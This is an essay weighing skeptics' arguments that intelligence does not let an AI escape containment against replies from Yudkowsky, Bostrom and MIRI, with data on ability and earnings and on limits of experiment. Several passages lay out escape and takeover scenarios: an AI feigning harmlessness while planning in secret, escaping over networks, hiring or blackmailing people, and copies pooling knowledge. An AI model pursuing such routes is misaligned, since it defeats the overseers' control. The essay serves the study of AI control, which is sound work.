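# Does greater intelligence help an AI escape human control? The skeptics' case and the replies

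## What do the skeptics claim, and against whom?

AI containment means limiting an AI system from outside, for example by isolating its hardware, restricting its access to networks and money, monitoring what it does, or shutting it down. The usual alternative is to shape the system's goals so that they don't lead it to do harm. Researchers have argued since the early 2000s over whether containment can work on a system far more intelligent than the people who run it. Intelligence here means skill at learning, predicting, planning and solving problems. It does not include strength, money, information or legal authority, though an intelligent system may be good at acquiring them.

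One camp holds that an AI sufficiently more intelligent than humans could overcome any restraint. The skeptics reply that intelligence gives an AI much less power than that, because physics, institutions and unpredictability limit what it can do. The skeptics include a magazine editor, an economist, a web developer and several computer scientists, and they do not all make the same argument.

### The position under attack

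Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an early full statement of the goals-first view. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines "Friendly AI" as systems that make real-world plans and benefit people rather than harm them, at any level of intelligence. Because the definition covers every level of intelligence, Yudkowsky ruled out methods that work at first but fail as the system improves, such as counting on the system being unintelligent or feeding it false information. He also told designers to assume that they could not constrain the system by force.

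Yudkowsky called this assumption "conservative" in the engineer's sense. An accountant making a cautious revenue estimate for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing it assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster assumes that an AI will need human cooperation to survive and that someone can shut it down if the first version goes wrong, while Yudkowsky's cautious designer assumes that the AI has its own advanced nanotechnology and that there will be no second try.

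If the assumption is meant as a safety margin, no amount of evidence that restraints usually hold can refute it. But Yudkowsky also thought an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence was the most likely outcome, as well as the prudent one to plan for, and evidence can count against that forecast.

He therefore wrote of safeguards, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He still wanted programmers to use them, and argued that a system with the right goals would help build protections against, say, a hardware fault that might corrupt those goals. He objected to piling up safeguards against a system that wants to escape, a contest he acted out in text-only role plays in 2002.

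The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the position in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gave the debate much of its vocabulary. He divided the ways of controlling an advanced AI into two. Capability control restricts what the system can do, and motivation selection restricts what it wants to do, as the EA Forum defines them. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, lists the main forms of capability control in *Superintelligence 13*, along with their weak points:

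- Boxing cuts down contact between the system and the world, but a system with no contact at all is useless.
- Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation pays.
- Stunting holds down its abilities or its information, though a strong system may infer a great deal from very little.
- Tripwires are tests that the system does not know about, with a shutdown if it crosses some line.

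Motivation selection runs from writing explicit rules to having the system work out what its makers would want on reflection.

According to a summary of his chapter written for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom wanted one kind of control or the other in place before a system reached superintelligence, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage and be impossible to limit. Grace adds a problem that doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence. Boxes and tripwires mostly stall a system, so someone else's unrestrained AI may overtake a careful developer's restrained one. She allows that this may be too pessimistic, since a restrained system could still be nearly as useful, or could help people reach a more stable situation.

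Bostrom also listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI bent on taking control of the world. Grace's summary of that chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, lists them as intelligence amplification (improving itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization combined can do. The summary describes two of them, social manipulation and hacking, as means of escaping human control. The others serve mainly to gain power and use it.

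### The skeptics

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" in 2008 for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In an April 2017 essay, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, that none of them is infinite, and that scientific problems need experiments as well as thought. He also denied that AI was improving exponentially, which is a separate dispute about speed. In remarks that Grace quotes, Kelly calls a badly behaved AI an engineering problem. He says people will change its algorithms, and he finds it hard to imagine how a system would come to lock them out.

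Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky on a shared blog starting in 2008, and MIRI later collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes the world almost at once. Hanson argued that most innovations have been small and have spread across many places, so we shouldn't expect any single project to get far ahead of the rest. In a later post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he said that the large economics literature on delegation had not shown that smarter agents are worse agents, other things being equal.

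Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made the most quoted attack in *Superintelligence*, a conference talk he gave in Zagreb on October 29, 2016, under the same title as Bostrom's book. The talk offers a series of short arguments, two of them about the trouble a genius would have getting an unwilling cat into a carrier. He also argued that people who cannot build a secure webcam could not be expected to write flawless ethics into a machine on the first try. That argument is awkward for his own side because it also casts doubt on attempts to confine an AI, since the box would be made largely of the same kind of software.

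MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017) conceded his point about the webcam. It treated bad engineering as a good reason not to attempt a complete ethics in one go, and favored systems with limited tasks and designs that tolerate error. This position differs noticeably from the 2001 demand for no unrecoverable mistakes, so a critic who addresses only the earlier position will miss part of MIRI's view.

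The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman wrote the most technical version of the skeptics' case, "AI will change the world, but won't take it over", in 2022. They argued that superior information processing helps less the further ahead a plan reaches, and that the real opponents of any rogue system would be people equipped with AI tools. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton distinguished intelligence from power and argued for controlling AI with ordinary means, many of them borrowed from computer security.

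These writers concede more than their reputation suggests. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, but he thinks some kind of AI singularity is possible, though highly unlikely. He also agrees that engineers should work out how to give AI systems values that match human ones. Cegłowski grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He says the limit might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and nobody knows how to find out. Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument a system far superior to all of today's humans in many fields, and they expect AI to surpass current human performance in hacking. This matters for containment because hacking is one of the two escape skills on Bostrom's list.

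### Three claims that need separating

Skeptics and critics tend to conflate three claims: that the benefits of greater intelligence level off, that something other than intelligence limits what an AI can do, and that the overseers grow stronger too. Each could be true while the others are false, and they have very different consequences for keeping an AI under control.

Diminishing returns means that each further step in intelligence adds less to the chance of success than the step before. If this holds for the skills that escape requires, and if the chance of success levels off at a low value, then a much smarter system is hardly more difficult to contain than its predecessor. People often leave out the second condition. The figures below are invented to illustrate why it matters.

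| Doublings of the system's ability | Chance of escape | Added by the last doubling | Chance that containment holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | | 90% |
| One | 50% | 40 points | 50% |
| Two | 80% | 30 points | 20% |
| Three | 90% | 10 points | 10% |
| Four | 95% | 5 points | 5% |

Returns diminish after the first doubling, as a skeptic would predict, but containment is still lost. The last two doublings add only 10 and then 5 percentage points to the system's chance of escape, yet each halves the remaining chance of containing it, from 20% to 10% and then to 5%.

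Now suppose the curve starts at 10% and never rises above 12%. Here the skeptic has a real argument, because performance has a low ceiling that more intelligence cannot raise. Containment therefore depends on how high the curve is when it flattens. Even a low ceiling is risky if it applies to each attempt separately, since twenty independent tries at 12% give about a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. Overseers who catch a failed attempt and shut the system down would cut that figure sharply, which is the argument for tripwires.

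The bottleneck claim concerns inputs other than intelligence, such as experiments, materials or time, that set the pace of a task. If a dangerous plan depends on such an input, overseers can guard it. A laboratory is harder to hide than reasoning, and slow physical work gives people time to notice. But this protects only against plans that need the scarce input. MIRI replied to Cegłowski that in a modern economy, an AI needs only an internet connection to trade stocks, hire people, rent computing power and copy its own code. Escaping over a network requires no new physics, so a bottleneck in science may delay a takeover a lot but an escape very little.

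The skeptics' most useful claim for containment is that overseers grow stronger too. Barak and Edelman object to comparing AI with the unaided humans of today, because future humans will have AI tools of their own. They suggest these tools could greatly extend the use of formally verified software, meaning programs that come with a mathematical proof that they meet their specification. If they are right, the table above has the wrong first column, because what matters is the capability gap, which is how much better the system is than its overseers and their tools at the tasks that decide whether it stays under control. If the overseers' tools double in ability at those tasks whenever the system does, the overseers stay in the top row however intelligent the system becomes.

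The overseers have to trust their AI tools. Barak and Edelman argue that they can, because AI systems with only short-term goals, such as writing a program to a specification, cannot by design be aiming at world domination. In a footnote they allow that training a system on short tasks could accidentally produce long-term goals, though they think preventing this is easier than aligning a system that is meant to care about the distant future. They may well be right, but their case for restraint still rests partly on a judgment about the tools' goals.

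### Escape and takeover

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions, some about escape and others about takeover. An AI system escapes when it acts outside the limits its overseers set, whether or not it gains any lasting power. A takeover happens when one or more AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back.

*Superintelligence 8* lays out Bostrom's scenario, in which escape is an intermediate step. Researchers build an AI that becomes useful for improving itself. It takes over that work, then plans in secret while appearing harmless, and escapes human control if it needs to. Only then does it act openly. The superpowers have to exceed the rest of civilization because the system must beat civilization at the end, but to escape it only has to beat one laboratory's security once.

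Barak and Edelman direct their argument at the end of this sequence. They say that loss of control, as they define it, requires a system more powerful than all of future humanity, pursuing plans that might involve founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories undetected. Unpredictability plausibly hinders plans of that length, but it matters much less for a task that takes only hours, such as finding a flaw in a network. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to be strongest at such short, checkable tasks. Someone could therefore accept their argument about takeover and still expect escapes.

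How much an escape matters then depends on what the system can do once it is out and whether people can undo the escape. If the skeptics are right about takeover, an escape is closer to a serious industrial accident than to the end of human control. People could then learn from failures, a possibility that Yudkowsky's 2001 design assumption did not allow for.

AI might also take over without escaping. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes such a scenario, which Hanson was answering in his post on agency. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured targets, and humans gradually lose influence without any single moment when anyone would say that things had gone wrong. For much of the scenario, the systems stay within the limits their overseers set.

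## Does greater intelligence bring power among animals and people?

Before an AI could escape or take over, it would have to turn its intelligence into power over people who may resist. In a talk posted on his site Idle Words, Cegłowski argued that this step is much harder than people worried about AI assume, drawing his evidence from cats, emus and a television comedy. In four of his arguments, someone with a huge advantage in intelligence fails at a simple task, and he infers that an AI with a huge advantage might fail too.

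| Argument | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking's cat | Stephen Hawking was vastly more intelligent than a cat, but he could not have talked an unwilling one into a carrier. | An AI that starts as software on a server, with no body, may be unable to make people do what it wants. |
| Einstein's cat | Einstein was burly and able-bodied, but he would have had to use force, and the cat could have put up a good fight. | Even an AI with a body might struggle to get its way. |
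| Emus | Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out emus in the 1930s, because the birds scattered. | Even organized groups with better technology can lose to less intelligent opponents. |
| Gilligan's Island | In the 1960s sitcom, a brilliant professor and six other castaways never manage to build a boat. | Intelligence is spread across a civilization, so a genius cut off from it can do little. |

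Cegłowski adds that a very wide gap in intelligence could be a handicap. People can't think like cats, and an AI might be no better at thinking like people. This argument is weaker now, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and so start with far more insight into people than anyone has into a cat.

The talk's emu story, told as a joke, also needs correcting. In November 1932, the Australian government sent Major G. P. W. Meredith to the Campion district of Western Australia to protect wheat farms from about 20,000 emus. He had two soldiers, two Lewis machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition, a much smaller force than the "motorized units" in the talk. The soldiers tried mounting a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't catch the birds and the ride was too rough for shooting. By the time the campaign ended in December, Meredith claimed 986 kills, about one for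 every ten rounds. The soldiers' method was poor, and people killed far more emus after the authorities switched to bounties. Hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

In the cat and emu cases, the less intelligent side only has to refuse or run away, so these cases are more relevant to takeover than to containment, where the less intelligent side has to confine the more intelligent one. Gilligan's Island is the closest case to containment, because the sea confines the professor. He stays on the island because he has no proper tools and no outside help, which supports isolating an AI thoroughly. But Cegłowski mentions that the professor once makes a radio out of coconuts, and a radio is the kind of channel to the outside that containment has to prevent.

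### MIRI's replies on cats and emus

MIRI answered the first cat argument by pointing out that an AI could hire people online. An AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could use TaskRabbit, an online service for odd jobs, just as a person could. This assumes that the AI has an internet connection, some money, and a way past any identity checks. A system that has escaped, or one whose owners let it run errands online, may have all three. Isolation and restricted access are meant to deny a system these things. The reply works against Cegłowski's point about bodies, but it leaves open whether a well-isolated system could get online.

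MIRI argues that Einstein could also have gotten the cat into the carrier without force, by taking the time to reward it for each small step until it walked in by itself. Force also depends on intelligence more than Cegłowski allows, since designing and aiming a rifle are both mental tasks, and a vet with a sedative doesn't have to be stronger than the cat.

MIRI thinks people are easier to influence than cats because they cooperate by habit and act on abstract ideas, so an AI could persuade, hire or blackmail them using only text or speech. Barak and Edelman are skeptical, and say that anyone who has tried to part a dog from its bone or a child from a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. But dogs and small children, like cats, are hard to influence because they don't follow arguments or accept an offer of wages next month, so their stubbornness is weak evidence about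 adults. Adults do have defenses that cats lack. Someone who understands an offer can also ask why it is so generous, and an employer can require a second person to approve anything risky.

In reply to the emu example, MIRI argued that repeated encounters favor the side that is more intelligent and adapts better. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. Mosquitoes are fast and each female can lay thousands of eggs, but researchers have developed a method of releasing males with a gene that makes them father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same until too few females remain to sustain the population.

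People have fought rats and mosquitoes for thousands of years without eliminating them, so this advantage can take a long time to have an effect. These animals are also a poor comparison for an AI's overseers, because they don't study their opponents and can adapt only by evolving or by learning to avoid a particular trap. Overseers can read the logs after a failed escape, repair the flaw and test the repair. In a repeated contest over containment, both sides may learn, and the outcome depends on which learns faster, whether the overseers notice the failures, and whether the system remembers anything from one attempt to the next. An AI that its overseers reset after every failure can't build up experience as the people fighting rats did. But if the first successful escape can't be undone, the overseers never get to use what they learn from it.

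### Brains or shared knowledge?

The reply to the Gilligan's Island argument depends on why humans dominate other species. In his essay "The Power of Intelligence" (2007), Yudkowsky attributed this dominance to brains. Humans have no armor, venom or impressive claws, yet they invented guns and walked on the moon. The argument for AI risk extends this point by analogy with chimpanzees, which have bodies much like ours but depend on us for their survival. The main difference between the two species is in the brain, so by this argument we would depend on a system as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond chimpanzees.

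Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, attributes human success mostly to culture rather than individual intelligence. In his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that individual humans aren't clever enough to survive on their own in most of the places where people live, and that they depend on techniques earlier generations worked out and passed on. One of his examples is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of the 1840s. Franklin's men died on and around King William Island, where Inuit families had lived for generations. The sailors were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they lacked the accumulated knowledge of how to hunt, dress and build shelter there, and they couldn't work it out in time.

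Hanson takes the same view, as do Barak and Edelman, who suggest that the human advantage over chimpanzees in passing on knowledge may matter more than the gap in intelligence between an individual human and chimpanzee. They say Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on, not because he was smarter. They also point out that people have made great advances since the scientific revolution with the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. By their rough figures, economic output has grown 10,000-fold and the distances we can measure in space a trillion-fold.

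Human power grew enormously while brains hardly changed, which favors culture as the explanation. But chimpanzees have lived in human homes and laboratories without picking up much of what people know, so the ability to absorb a culture must depend on the brain. MIRI makes the related point that this ability is general. Our ancestors built no submarines or particle accelerators, so whatever makes people better than mice at building them must have evolved for other purposes. It seems most likely that a change in brains made culture possible and that culture then produced most of the growth in human power.

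Barak and Edelman doubt that another increase in intelligence, this time in AI, would have a comparable effect. They draw an analogy with computing. Many simple computing devices can perform only a restricted range of calculations, but once a device passes a certain threshold of complexity, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. Beyond that threshold, the resources of the whole system set the limit, and the sophistication of each part matters much less. Barak and Edelman think humans passed a similar threshold, and that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck in what humanity can achieve since the development of language.

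Kelly, who is on their side of the wider dispute, objects that all such computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, which nobody can do in practice. He was arguing against the idea of running human minds on silicon, but his point applies here too. A large enough crowd with pencils and paper could carry out every calculation a chess engine makes, but not before the game ended. Containment also has deadlines, and a security team that needed ten years to understand how a system got through a firewall would understand it too late to help.

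MIRI's reply to Gilligan's Island accepts that knowledge and numbers matter, but says this makes AI more dangerous. It asks readers to imagine a server farm as "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is a thin computer that slots into a rack) instead of as one colossal Einstein. Culture gives humans their power because many people learn things, pass them on and store them for the next generation. But raising and educating an expert takes decades, teaching loses a lot along the way, and much of what an expert knows dies with them. Anyone with the hardware can copy a trained AI exactly, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. If one copy discovers something useful, it can send the result to the others. The copies also don't need to rebuild civilization from nothing, because they start with a large part of what humanity has written down.

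Experience can be pooled in the same way. MIRI imagines an old doctor who has seen 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, or 100,000 visits in all. It estimates that about as many people have contact with Britain's National Health Service every 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's records would therefore have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical practice. This figure is too high, since a patient's record leaves out much of what a doctor notices in the room, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the system would still have more experience than any doctor.

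If Henrich is right, the skeptics can't treat the limits of a lone genius as the limits of AI. They have two good replies. First, Barak and Edelman can say that people have access to the same knowledge and will have AI tools to help them use it. That is true of whatever the systems share with us, but not of what copies might share only with each other. Second, copying and sharing need hardware and connections, which overseers can control. Copies of a model all have what it learned in training, but what one copy works out during a job usually stays in that job's record unless the copy can write to a shared memory, message another copy or influence later training. Overseers can count the running copies and monitor or close the channels between them more easily than they can measure a system's intelligence. The cultural account therefore makes AI look more dangerous if it is unrestrained, but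 it also suggests practical ways to restrain it.

Kelly rejects talk of wider and narrower gaps because he thinks intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The computer scientist Edward Felten answered him with an example from baseball in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing center field takes several separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, but every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so it makes sense to call them better center fielders. Kelly also argues that engineering always involves tradeoffs, so no single system will beat people at everything. He may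 be right, but an AI doesn't need to beat people at everything to escape. It could be worse than its overseers at some tasks and still be better at finding flaws in their software. Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one kind of thinking after another, and the skills that matter for escape could be among the first.

### Ability, income and office

Many of the best numbers on people come from the Nordic countries, where the armed forces tested most young men and researchers can link the scores to earnings decades later. Barak and Edelman cite Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) for the average scores of Swedish men in various jobs. The scale runs from 1 to 9 and is designed to have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

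| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |

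Barak and Edelman note that the leaders, whose decisions reach furthest ahead or affect the most people, score lower than the doctors and economists but mostly earn more. They take this as a sign that intelligence helps less with long-term strategy than with technical work. The table also contains evidence against them. Every group of leaders scores above average, and the scores of chief executives rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence matters less as decisions affect more people. Still, the heads of large firms are not typically exceptionally intelligent. The NZ Herald reports a separate analysis of Swedish data, led by Renée Adams, that put the median chief executive of a large company in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability.

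*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) gives the skeptics stronger evidence. It compared the scores of 59,387 Swedish-born men on the army's cognitive test, taken at 18 or 19, with their average earnings over eleven years around the age of 40. Average scores rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year ($57,300, as converted by Fortune, 2023), then leveled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) described a similar pattern for occupational prestige. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

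The actual average in this sample was 5.45, according to the excerpt in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023). If the men in the table above came from a similar population, the leaders' advantage over the average man is about a fifth of a standard deviation smaller than it looks.

Three weeks after the Swedish paper came out, Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, reported the same kind of analysis for at least 336,000 Finnish men and found no plateau. The Finnish and Swedish curves looked remarkably alike below the top tenth of earners, but above that point the Swedish curve flattens while the Finnish one gets steeper. The top 1% of Finnish earners had an average test score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles above the average for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Between the 80th and 90th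 percentiles of earnings, the average score rose by only 8 percentiles. Finnish records also understate the very highest wages, which would tend to hide a rise at the top, so the real curve may be even steeper.

Terviö could not explain the difference between the countries. He suggested that Swedish records might separate wages from investment income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden might have made less effort on the test. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024), a later and larger study, covered more than 350,000 men from each of Finland and Norway. Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports nearly the same pattern in both countries. The top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation above the median earner, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom 1%. Some men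 with high scores earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had very low scores. The Swedish plateau may be real, but it doesn't appear in Finland or Norway, so we can't assume it holds generally.

Even a real plateau would not show that ability stops helping. Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how intelligent successful people are, whereas the question about AI is how successful more intelligent agents are, and the two can have different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 men of moderate ability and 50 of high ability are looking for work. Each moderate-ability man has a 4% chance of ending up in a well-paid job and a 2% chance of ending up in a top job, and high ability multiplies both chances by five. Then 40 moderate-ability men and 10 high-ability men get well-paid jobs, while 20 and 5 get top jobs. One man in five has high ability in both groups, so average ability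 is the same and the curve looks flat, even though a high-ability man is five times as likely as a moderate-ability man to reach the top.

Luck can also make the most successful people less skilled on average than those just below them, even when skill helps everyone. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) in which simulated agents go through a series of trials and each success makes the next one more likely. Highly skilled agents do well, but they are rare and have little room to improve. Moderately skilled agents are much more common, and some of them get lucky early, keep winning, and take many of the top places.

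Terviö also examined how earnings vary with ability, which is the relevant comparison here. Average earnings rank rose with test scores across the whole range, almost linearly between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability and slightly more steeply above that.

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested whether there is a threshold, such as an IQ of 120, beyond which more ability does no good or even does harm. They used four long-running studies with 48,558 participants in the United States and Britain, and looked at education, work, health and social life. Ability in youth had either a moderate to strong effect that was close to linear or practically no effect, and almost none of the curves bent enough to matter. On average, ability accounted for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people, depending on the kind of outcome. Greater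 intelligence therefore keeps helping, but other factors account for most of the differences in how people's lives turn out.

Some of that is luck and family background, which the University of Amsterdam (2023) mentioned in its account of the Swedish plateau, and some is personality. Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, used psychologists' ratings of Swedish recruits after an interview. Men who ended up unemployed or on very low pay tended to lack the traits the psychologists were looking for more than they lacked cognitive ability. Cognitive ability better predicted earnings above the median and wages in skilled work.

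Jobs also differ in how people get them. Medical schools select students largely on academic results, while mayors need votes, so we would expect doctors to score higher. We can learn a lot about admissions and elections from the gap between 7.4 and 6.2, but much less about whether a more intelligent mayor would run a town better, and less still about an AI trying to escape, which wouldn't need to win an election or impress a board of directors. Technical achievement is a closer comparison, and high scorers have a large advantage there. Terviö cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) on patent filing among Finnish men. About 7% of the men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

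All these studies compare people with other people, who are nearly identical by the standards of the AI debate. Everyone who sat the Swedish test had the same kind of brain and could draw on the same language, schools and libraries. Yudkowsky made this point in "The Power of Intelligence" about the stock comparison between a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire executive with an IQ of 120. He wrote that social skills and enthusiasm also come from the brain, and that very few chief executives are chimpanzees. The studies do count against the claim that extra intelligence stops being useful a little above the human average. But they don't show how useful a far larger advantage would be, because a test score only measures where someone stands among other people. A system that got every question right would be above the top of the scale by an amount the test couldn't measure.

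## What can thought not do without the physical world?

However intelligent an AI became, it would still have to find things out, and Kelly thinks this would limit it more than any lack of intelligence. He made the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), in response to people who expected the first smarter-than-human AI to transform the world within days. In one of their scenarios, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power in a few hours, learns to design proteins in a few more, and emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later, a courier delivers the parts of a first microscopic machine. Kelly imagines such an AI appearing in 2045 and asks what would happen the next day. He answers "not much", because he thinks people who expect more are confusing intelligence with work.

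Kelly's main example is medicine. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things can take months or years because cells grow at their own pace. A faster thinker would design the experiment sooner and then wait as long as anyone else. Kelly also says physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider, a machine that smashes particles together at high speed.

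Kelly's argument is a little too strong. Peter Higgs and others used theory to predict the particle now named after him in 1964, so thought can produce a correct idea about a particle that no machine has detected. But physicists couldn't be sure the idea was correct until the Large Hadron Collider found the particle in 2012. The argument works better as a claim about knowledge than about ideas. A brilliant thinker may guess right, but can't tell without experiments which of several plausible guesses is correct.

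Kelly argued in 2017 that simulation does not remove this dependence on the physical world. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and researchers have to compare the two to learn whether the missing part matters. A simulation that included every detail would run slower than reality.

Chemistry shows how quickly the required computation can grow. Suppose we use a coarse grid, with ten positions in each of three directions, to describe where an electron might be. One electron needs 1,000 numbers, one for each point on the grid. Two electrons need a million, because every combination of positions gets its own number. A water molecule has ten electrons and would need 10^30 numbers, far more than any computer can store. Chemists therefore approximate. Their most common method, density functional theory, records only how densely the electrons are packed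 at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. It often works well, but its errors vary from one material to another, and a more intelligent chemist would still need measurements to find out how large they are.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram gives a more general reason to expect such limits. He argues that many systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that no one can predict their exact behavior using much less computation than the systems themselves perform. This limit would apply to AIs as well as people. But in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he also argues that every such system has pockets of regularity where shortcuts work. Engineers, for example, can tell whether a bridge will stand without tracking every atom in the steel. A more intelligent AI might find more of these shortcuts, but it couldn't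 create one where none exists.

### How much can a thinker infer from little data?

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate what a small amount of data can reveal. In his short story *That Alien Message*, published four months before Kelly's essay, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a binary code. The first 4,194,304 bits form a single picture from a universe with different physics, and another picture arrives ten years later. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, and they work out much of the other universe's physics from the first few pictures. Later they realize that the senders are not very bright and that our own universe is probably a simulation on the senders' computers. They pretend to be stupid, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and escape.

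Yudkowsky writes that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. In theory, the video has more than enough capacity to carry the information this would take. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so on average it can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty bits that each rule out half are enough to pick one possibility out of about a million, and a webcam produces millions of bits a second.

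But most of those bits repeat each other or have nothing to do with the question, as the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued in 2023. titotal worked through the apple example. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than that. A webcam would show the two apples falling side by side, not toward each other. To a viewer who didn't already know about the enormous planet underneath, that would look like evidence against the idea that masses attract.

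To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance, and an enclosure to keep out drafts, so no one makes such a measurement by accident. titotal also tricked readers who tried to deduce relativity from the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass. Both pictures were generated by software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

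Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider relativity, and said it might still prefer Newton's theory. He could be right, but titotal's objection has force when an agent has to act, because it then needs to know which hypothesis to rely on.

The dispute about the apple hardly matters for most AI systems, because any system with internet access can look up general relativity. It does matter for what Bostrom called stunting, which includes limiting the information a system gets. If titotal is right, stunting can keep a system from learning facts that its data really doesn't contain, such as a randomly chosen password, which no amount of thought about physics would reveal. It would be much harder to keep a language model from learning how people think or how common software works, because its training data contains a lot about both.

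The escape in Yudkowsky's story also depends on more than thought. The humans learn from the aliens' experiments by reading their physics papers. They use alien laboratories to make their first machines, and they pay an alien to mix the ingredients. They also get half a billion years to think during three alien days, which makes them about 60 billion times faster than their captors.

### How many experiments can intelligence save?

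Suppose a research project takes ten years, six for experiments and four for thought. An AI that thought infinitely fast would eliminate the four years of thought, so the project would go only 1.67 times as fast (10 divided by 6). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps little once the other parts take up nearly all the time.

This calculation assumes that the AI needs the same experiments. If choosing experiments better halves the number needed, the project takes three years and goes 3.3 times as fast. The table continues the calculation, still assuming infinitely fast thought.

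| Experimental time still needed | Length of the project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6 years | 1.67 times |
| One-half | 3 years | 3.3 times |
| One-tenth | About 7 months | 17 times |
| One-hundredth | About 3 weeks | 167 times |

Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science considerably, and his critics accept that science needs experiments. They disagree about how far down this table intelligence can take us. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. That would correspond to the bottom row.

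The essay gives several examples of advances that came long after people had the materials for them. Ancient civilizations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first one on record flew in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody used one to discover cells until the 17th century. These cases show that a lack of ideas can delay progress for centuries. We can't tell from them how common such delays are, because we only recognize a missed opportunity after somebody has found it.

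In another example, half the participants in a study recognized Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits by the essay's estimate. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like, so they only needed enough detail to distinguish him from the other faces they knew. Prior knowledge reduces the amount of new data needed, and an AI trained on much of what humans have written has a lot of it. That knowledge would help least with unsolved scientific problems, where nobody has written down the answer.

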